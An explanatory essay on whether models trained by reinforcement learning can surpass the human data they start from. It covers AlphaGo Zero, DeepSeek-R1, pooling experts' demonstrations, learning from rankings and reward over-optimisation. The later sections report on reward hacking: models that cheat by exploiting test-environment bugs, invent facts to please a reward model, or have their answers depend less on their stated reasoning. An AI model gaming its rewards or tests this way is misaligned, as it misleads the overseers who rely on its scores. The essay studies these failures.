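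The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was better than the best human players comes from its matches against earlier programs, not from its win over the human-trained network, whose teachers were amateurs. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger AlphaGo Zero network later won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

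The ceiling argument applies to a model that only imitates human data, but not necessarily to one that goes on to learn from reward. AlphaGo Master began by imitating human games, then trained with the same RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero and became far better than its teachers. The human games may still have held Master back, which would help explain why it lost to AlphaGo Zero. However, Master also used handcrafted features of the board, and we cannot tell from the match how much each mattered.

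Self-play had a small shortfall in Go partly because the method avoided the usual difficulties of RL. In each position, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to match the search by minimising

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log p(a) + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

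Here z is the game's result, v is the network's prediction of it, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss of SFT, with the search providing the demonstrations. Each game therefore provided a target for every move in every position, as well as one final result.

Self-play also meant that success was never rare. To protect the quality of the training data, Silver and colleagues let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. An equally strong network would pass by luck about 2% of the time. They also drew training positions from the latest 500,000 games instead of only the newest. Learning was smooth, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect.

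All this required exact knowledge of the rules, which the program used to simulate moves and score finished games. The search helped in play as well as in training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, the larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Without search, it was rated slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion.

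### Starting from human data

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time. The program first learned to imitate anonymised human games. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that imitation alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, roughly equal to a gold-level human player, in 95% of games. RL then improved the agents in a league, where they kept adapting their strategies to defeat one another. In the final version, which DeepMind (2019) described in October, the league still started only with agents trained by imitation.

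*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of officially ranked human players. RL took it well past the typical player, though not clearly past the best one. Imitation probably came first because self-play provides an evenly matched opponent, but two beginners can learn to beat each other without learning much that works against a skilled player. In terms of the identity, imitation probably prevented a very large shortfall.

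Language models usually start from human data too, even when developers call the RL "pure". *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL without any SFT. *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, received mathematics, programming and logic problems, with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule-based program rewarded correct answers and the right format, but did not score the reasoning itself.

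Training ran GRPO for 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, the competition problems also used to test on-policy distillation, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accounts of the paper's first version, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without demonstrations of either.

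These scores were well above the average for human competitors, but Guo and colleagues do not compare them with the best competitors' scores. Later models have scored higher. R1-Zero remains useful evidence because its developers disclosed how they trained it, which leaves less doubt about how much of the gain came from RL.

Despite the shared "Zero" in their names, AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including much written mathematical reasoning and some answers by OpenAI's models that appeared on web pages. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure let it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. If every training problem had been as hard for it as the average AIME problem, 93% of groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct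 answer at the start of RL.

Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They point out that written solutions often omit the steps where the writer checks or reconsiders something. Their final model, DeepSeek-R1, provides a partial test of this suspicion, because its training began with SFT on a few thousand examples of more readable, conversational reasoning.

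| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024, % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions, % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Competitive programming, rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

SFT alone left the model well behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. RL then made up much of the difference. The final model did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better at programming, but worse on the olympiad and the science questions. The stages also differed in their data and rewards, including a reward for keeping to one language that slightly lowered performance. The results therefore support RL after demonstrations more clearly than leaving the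 demonstrations out.

### Demonstrations of knowledge the model lacks

Human answers can be poor targets even when they are all correct. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, develops an argument from a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, about questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. SFT teaches the model to state what it knows when it knows the demonstrated answer, but it also trains the model to give answers it does not know. The model may simply memorise each such answer, which does no harm, but any general habit it learns from these examples will be to state things it does not know.

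People who write demonstrations cannot easily avoid this, because they do not know what the model knows. Copying a stronger model's answers creates the same problem. The student may learn to make up facts where it lacks the stronger model's knowledge, and to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. The fourth premise of the ceiling argument then fails, because the learner lacks the knowledge that made the demonstrator's policy good.

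Suppose a model would get 70% of new questions right and the rest wrong if it answered them all. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A demonstrator who knows every answer can always answer, earning an average of 1. A model that copies this habit averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, but it would average 0.7 if it responded "I don't know" to the questions it would get wrong. RL can teach the model to distinguish those questions from the rest because it scores the model's own answers.

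Whether it does so depends on the reward. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right and a wrong answer costs c, answering is worthwhile when

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so c is 0 and the model should always guess. Goldberg therefore suggests a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strong penalty for wrong answers, but he warns that the balance is hard to get right. RL also cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so he proposes using SFT first to teach the model to say it.

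One reader of the essay pointed out, as an objection, that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, made things up more often than its SFT version, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Another replied that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. If the judges sometimes missed invented facts, the result would fit the second premise, because they could not rank an answer lower for an error they missed.

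The argument also does not show that RL in the narrow sense is necessary, because Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL. A developer could test the model on each question, write "I don't know" as the target wherever it failed, and train on the results by SFT. This would avoid the policy gradient but still require checking the model's own answers, so the argument supports only the claim that the model needs feedback on what it produces.

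### Which tasks have such a reward

The third premise holds fully in Go, where the rules determine who has won and nobody needs to know the best move. It holds less fully for R1-Zero's mathematics problems, where the reward depended on whether the model's answer matched a reference answer. RL with reference answers can train directly only on problems that somebody has already solved. A model could still learn to solve all of them, which perhaps no single person could do, and then apply its skill to unsolved problems.

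A proof checker removes this restriction, because it needs only a precise statement of the theorem. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL with a formal proving system. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes it as the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

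Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning well beyond games and mathematics. They argue that AI research has moved from an era of simulation, when RL mastered games, to an era of human data, when models gained breadth by imitating people but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect an "era of experience" to follow, in which systems learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. They imagine that a model trained to reason like the people of its time might have explained physical events by spirits 5,000 years ago and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago, and that only experiments could have shown it what was wrong with either explanation.

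They object to human feedback when it is prejudgement, meaning that an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. A person who reports a consequence, such as by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty, provides what they call a grounded reward. An expert who only reads the recipe does not. Grounded rewards could also come from exam results, heart rates, energy use or measurements of a material's strength.

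This greatly increases the number of tasks with an outcome to measure, but someone still has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine sleep, heart rate and steps taken. The network would then adjust over time according to how satisfied the user is. This partly restores the limit set by human judgement, because users can correct only the faults they notice. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that the reward matches what people want. If it doesn't, the reward can rise while the quality it should measure falls.

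For some tasks, a reliable outcome measure is hard to find, and Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. For the general tasks in DeepSeek-R1's training, they used reward models fitted to preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because the model learned to exploit them when trained for longer. The premise holds only if the outcome is something other than a judge's opinion of the answer, and an essay may have no other outcome to measure.

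RL's success in games may not carry over to other tasks, even when a good reward exists. Silver and Sutton concede that the RL systems of the simulation era did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many loosely defined rewards. They expect language models to help, because these models already have broad knowledge and can act through computers. DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof partly support this view, since neither relied on an opponent to play against, but both could make millions of attempts and have a program check each result.

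For many tasks, checking each attempt takes too long for large-scale RL. Solutions to software engineering problems were slow enough to check that DeepSeek did little RL on them for R1, which improved only modestly on its predecessor at such work. Guo and colleagues expected to reduce the delay by running evaluations in parallel with training. Physical experiments are slower still. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training. If each had been a day-long experiment, a laboratory running 1,000 at once would have needed more than 14 years.

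Drug development has a lot of room for improvement, since nobody knows the best treatment for most diseases, but each trial of a new drug is slow and expensive. Silver and Sutton note that even AI-assisted design cannot make such trials finish overnight, and suggest that the delay may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. A simulator can replace some experiments, but a policy trained in one learns to do well in the simulator, even where the simulator differs from reality.

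## The case that demonstrations and rankings can also surpass people

A model trained on human data may do better than any of the people who supplied it. It usually learns from many people, who make different mistakes, and people can often judge work that they could not do themselves. These are reasons to doubt the ceiling argument, that the people who supply the data limit how well a model can do. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also makes that argument about imitation.

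### Pooling many people's demonstrations

Suppose three experts each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

A majority of 11 such experts is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

SFT can collect these votes. If the training data contain every expert's answer to every question, the model learns to give each answer as often as the experts do. Sampling from those probabilities gains nothing, because the model's expected reward is then the average of the k experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's:

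$$J(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

The gain comes from sampling the trained model's answers at a low temperature τ, where the chance of each answer is proportional to $\pi(y)^{1/\tau}$. If 60% of the experts answered a question correctly, the model answers correctly 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Near 0, it almost always gives the most common answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts.

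In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform every expert who produced its data, which they call transcendence. They trained 50-million-parameter models on written records of games from a public chess site, capping the players' ratings. The models saw the moves and results but never a board or the rules. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

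Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake. If different players make different mistakes, choosing the most common move avoids most of them.

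A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not play like an error-prone 2,000-rated one. Moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, as they should if this explanation is right. But they could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, and they had only three datasets. They also stress that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions no expert could devise.

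Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, confirmed the voting effect by training GPT-2 on text about fictional people and places, generated by simulated experts whose knowledge they controlled. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. The correct answer could win with only about 20 votes because the other 80 experts spread theirs over many wrong answers.

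Specialisation can help even without a lower temperature. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's, each scores 55% on a test divided equally between the fields. But if each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that copies the text exactly scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. The averaging formula above does not apply here because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could become highly accurate when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

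A model may also combine facts that different people know. If one expert knows which city a company is based in and another knows who that city's mayor is, the model could name the mayor of the company's home city even though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that training will favour this kind of reasoning when chaining facts is simpler than memorising every combination. Unlike a vote, this reasoning can produce an answer that none of the experts would have given, but somebody still has to supply each fact.

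Software can improve demonstrations. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), people remotely controlled a robot to carry a plate of loose tomatoes, stand a marker on its end or pour wine. They succeeded in at most one of ten attempts on each task, although they could say immediately what had gone wrong. A coding agent then wrote programs that adjusted risky commands, such as tilting the plate too far, and revised the programs using recordings of earlier attempts. With these programs running, the operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Policies that imitated the assisted attempts succeeded in 60% to 70%, also with the programs running. The policies therefore did far better than unaided people, but no better than people with the same help.

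### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

The operators could recognise failure without being able to avoid it, and rankings can use this kind of knowledge. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate the movement by controlling the robot's joints, and it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward it. The researchers instead watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip in each pair. They used these choices for RLHF, collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reported double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that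 could track the rotations because it took earlier movements into account.

Rankings can also show what poor demonstrators were trying to do. If three learner drivers cover 10, 20 and 30 metres and a judge ranks longer drives higher, a reward for each metre would fit the ranking. That reward would keep rising beyond 30 metres, so RL could use it to train a better driver than any of the three.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called their version of this idea T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 games by partly trained programs and ranked them by score. They fitted a reward model to the ranking and trained a new policy on it with PPO. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while a method that imitated the demonstrations scored below their average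 in all eight. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

The extrapolation was not always reliable. T-REX scored zero on Hero, and its huge score on Q\*bert came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations had shown this trick, and the reward model predicted the game's true score poorly, so luck probably played a part.

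Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on demonstrations by human novices, ranked by their true scores, and it beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. In another test, people ranked the programs' demonstrations. They put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order, and T-REX still surpassed the demonstrator in five of eight games. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes a method that needs no judge. The method adds noise to an imitating policy to produce a series of demonstrations that it can rank automatically.

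In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the posters' own summaries, and hired judges made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Judges preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model about ten times as large only 43% of the time, so imitation did slightly worse than the demonstrators. The figure for an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

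The judges preferred these summaries to the demonstrations, but might have written better demonstrations themselves. Ordinary users wrote the demonstrations, and nobody had asked them to meet the judges' standards. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test SFT on careful demonstrations that had cost as much to collect as the comparisons. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) suggests that training on better summaries would have narrowed the gap. It used 100 written human comments to improve a model's summaries, then trained on the improved versions by SFT. Evaluators preferred the results to human summaries 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, so without any RL the model did about as well as people.

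### Rankings without RL

Christiano, Brown, Stiennon and their colleagues all used RL to train their policies on a learned reward. That reward was based on human judgement, or could have been. The experiments therefore show how well policies trained from rankings can perform, but not whether a developer can match that performance without the difficulties of RL.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO, which fits the rankings directly, can also take a model beyond its examples. One simple test started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training the original model with DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised the average to 81. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average stayed close to 5.9. DPO had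 taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, so it turned nearly every word into a heading.

In a more practical test, they started with an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They paired answers from a model that averaged 57.5 with answers from one that averaged 45.8, and always labelled the stronger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with preference data that relied on much stronger models. It improved to 59.3 even when the preferred answers came from the model that averaged 45.8 and the rejected ones from a still weaker model.

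Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the direction of its parameter vector θ. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's vector and the perfect one, θ\*. A classifier with α = 1 is always right, and one with α = 0 is guessing. If a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher, its vector moves on average along the difference between theirs. With the teachers' vectors scaled to length 1,

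$$(\theta_{\text{better}} - \theta_{\text{worse}}) \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_{\text{better}} - \alpha_{\text{worse}} > 0$$

The difference between the two teachers points partly towards the perfect classifier, no matter how poor both teachers are. The rest is the teachers' errors, which in high dimensions are usually unrelated to the student's errors.

The proof gives little indication of how large the gain will be. For example, teachers with α = 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time, and a student with α = 0.6 is right 70.5% of the time. If all their errors are unrelated, training can raise the student's accuracy to at most 70.8% before the teachers' errors outweigh the useful part of the signal. Training for much longer would lower the student's accuracy to about 55%.

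A difference in quality does not always help either. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from models of 32 or 14 billion, the student got worse. They suspect DPO taught it to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own. They also labelled answers by model size rather than human judgement, and the student only matched one trained with an existing recipe. They suggest that rankings of human-level answers might train a superhuman model, but leave this to future work.

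### What people cannot tell apart

Pooling experts' answers removes only the errors they don't share. Suppose a group of experts all believe the same wrong answer to 20% of questions, and on the rest each is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. Each expert is right 60% of the time overall, as in the first example, but a vote can be right at most 80% of the time, however many experts take part. Where the experts share a misconception, lowering the temperature only makes the model more likely to repeat it. Specialists can correct such an error only if they write enough of the text on the subject.

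Rankings have a similar limit, because judges who cannot multiply cannot tell whether 408 or 418 is the right answer. Majority voting can make weak judgements more reliable. If each judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges will pick it 98% of the time. At 51%, the same reliability requires about 10,500 judges, and at 50% no number is enough. If most judges share a bias towards the worse answer, adding more of them makes the wrong label more likely.

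A reward model can sometimes exceed this limit by generalising from comparisons people can make to ones they cannot, as T-REX did when it extrapolated from poor games to better ones. But judges cannot confirm that the model is right about comparisons they cannot make themselves. What they can assess also depends on what they see. Christiano and colleagues' method failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert with human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of the game were confusing.

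Even a perfect judge's ranking does not show how much better one answer is than another, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. For example, a model might be able to work either quickly or carefully but be unable to tell in advance which problems are hard. On the 60% that are easy, both methods give the right answer, and judges slightly prefer the quick one because it is shorter. Only the careful method gets the other 40% right. The quick method wins 60% of the comparisons, so training on rankings may favour it, whereas a reward for correct answers would favour the careful method because it solves all the problems.

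More labels would not help, because the same rankings could arise if the quick method were much better on easy problems and the careful one only slightly better on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting in which training only chooses among $m$ methods the model already has. For any algorithm that learns from rankings, there are goals on which the best achievable policy does better by a factor of at least the order of $\sqrt{m}$. This is a worst case, and they note that rankings have worked well for teaching models to follow instructions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method based only on rankings, including DPO and RLHF, can always find the model that people would most prefer.

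Consistent scores from judges would supply the missing information. But Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores. In their simulated robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to scores, even when the scores were exact.

### What would count as beating reward

A policy trained on human data can surpass the people who supplied the data without surpassing a policy trained on outcomes. It surpasses the outcome-trained policy only if $J_H$ exceeds $J_{RL}$ on a measure that does not depend on the judges' opinions, such as a game's score or the share of programs that pass their tests. Both policies should start from the same model and use similar amounts of compute and data, and the RL run should be well tuned. The human-derived policy would also have to come from SFT or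 direct preference fitting to show that its advantage does not depend on RL.

Most of these experiments do not make that comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their chess models with the players in the data, Brown and colleagues mainly compared T-REX with its demonstrators and with imitation, and Stiennon and colleagues had no measure of summary quality apart from human judgement. Christiano and colleagues came closest, because they also trained policies on the true rewards. On their simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave nearly the same results as the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained directly on that reward. The comparisons contained no extra information about the goal, so the learned reward was probably easier to optimise.

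In Enduro, a racing game, human judgement made a larger difference. A policy trained on the game's own score seldom discovered how to overtake other cars. Human judges tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so a policy trained on their preferences could start learning before it had overtaken a car, and it ended with a higher score. The result comes from a single run with human feedback, and another RL algorithm did about as well using only the game's score. Human judgement reduced the optimisation shortfall in Enduro by rewarding early progress, but it did not raise the best achievable score, and the policy still needed RL to learn from the judgements.

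## Does the reward stay a good measure while it is being optimised?

The ceiling argument assumes a well-specified reward, one whose highest-scoring policy is also the policy the developer wants. Let r be the quality the developer cares about and $\hat r$ the reward in training, with averages J and $\hat J$ under a given policy. The condition is then

$$\pi \text{ maximises } \hat J \text{ over } \Pi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ maximises } J \text{ over } \Pi$$

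where Π contains every policy the optimiser can reach. A reward that is right about typical answers can still fail this condition. Suppose the check for 17 × 24 returns 1 for 408 and 0 for everything else, except that a bug makes it return 2 for 000. The imaginary model writes 408 once in 100 attempts and 000 once in a million. A developer who tried the check on 10,000 of the model's answers would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Yet the policy with the highest reward writes 000 every time.

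Mistakes in demonstrations do less damage than mistakes in the reward, because SFT copies them only as often as they occur. But if a check wrongly scores 418 slightly above 408, the best policy under that check always writes 418.

Training usually stops before the measured reward reaches its maximum, so a developer might want a stronger guarantee, that raising the measured reward never lowers the true one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that this requirement is very restrictive. Trivial cases aside, the two rewards would have to rank all policies in the same order. Few real rewards meet this condition, so it matters how far a developer can optimise an imperfect reward before it stops being a good measure.

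### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a learned reward tracks the true reward as it is optimised. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. This makes the true reward cheap to measure, but it leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they really want.

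They optimised in two ways, by Best-of-N sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

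Setting the derivatives, $a - 2bd$ and $a - b\ln d - b$, to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-N | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward under Best-of-N peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence with n answers is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers the true reward falls to 0.66, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. For RL, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20, falls to 0.79 at 100 and reaches zero at 148. In the experiments too, RL moved further from the starting model than Best-of-N did before the true reward peaked.

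Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the true reward's variance, two-thirds of every gain in score would be a gain in true reward, however high the score went. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores remained a better measure of the true reward during optimisation.

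Methods that fit preferences directly, such as DPO, also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

### What later experiments have revised

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

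$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Increasing the divergence K is useful only up to about ln M. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the limit is about 6 with 600 comparisons and about 13 with 300,000, so doubling it requires squaring the amount of data. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, so they did not test RL training.

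In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies by RL, using models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in measured reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. In single runs with other penalty strengths, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 with stronger ones.

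Behaviour can change a lot while the gold score stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked their models about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against another did so in 17% to 30%, but left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model could check facts. The first gave higher scores to confident detail and the second to the appearance of diligence, and each policy learned to produce what its reward model rewarded.

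### When the reward is a test

A verifiable reward has no learned reward model to exploit, but a test can still fail to measure what its author intended. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public code benchmarks, which found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found the same gap when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure (95%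 interval 5 to 40 hours), more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those runs were excluded (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure. Other evidence led METR to think that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software work. METR tested a finished model, so its results do not establish which part of training produced the cheating, but they do show how much can depend on the scoring rule. If a developer had used the unfiltered results as a reward, every successful cheat would have received as much reward as an honest solution.

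A test can also score answers correctly but miss something else the developer wants. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the final answer only. They measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points. RL improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. This is a problem if people are meant to read the reasoning to check how the model reached its answer, though not if the developer wants only answers. A little SFT on good reasoning before RL, or an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer, largely corrected the problem.

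In medicine and science, answers to open questions rarely have a single test, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Every 25 updates, they asked three stronger models to rejudge the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end.

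Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the checker, agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, but this was measured on the starting model's answers. RL then reinforced answers that the checker graded too generously, so the checker's errors accounted for a growing share of the policy's gains.

### Better optimisation finds more of the faults

Zhang's own experiment had a much milder result. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or about 100 others. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. An audit found that 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were definitely wrong. Yet after training, the two versions of the model scored only 0.2 points apart on new problems, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400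 updates. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, so RL seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to make them more often.

Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of the measured gain that was not real rose from 7% to 39% over 600 updates. Training length is not the only difference, because Wang and colleagues trained their policies against a learned reward model, which may have more faults that a policy can easily find than a set of unit tests does.

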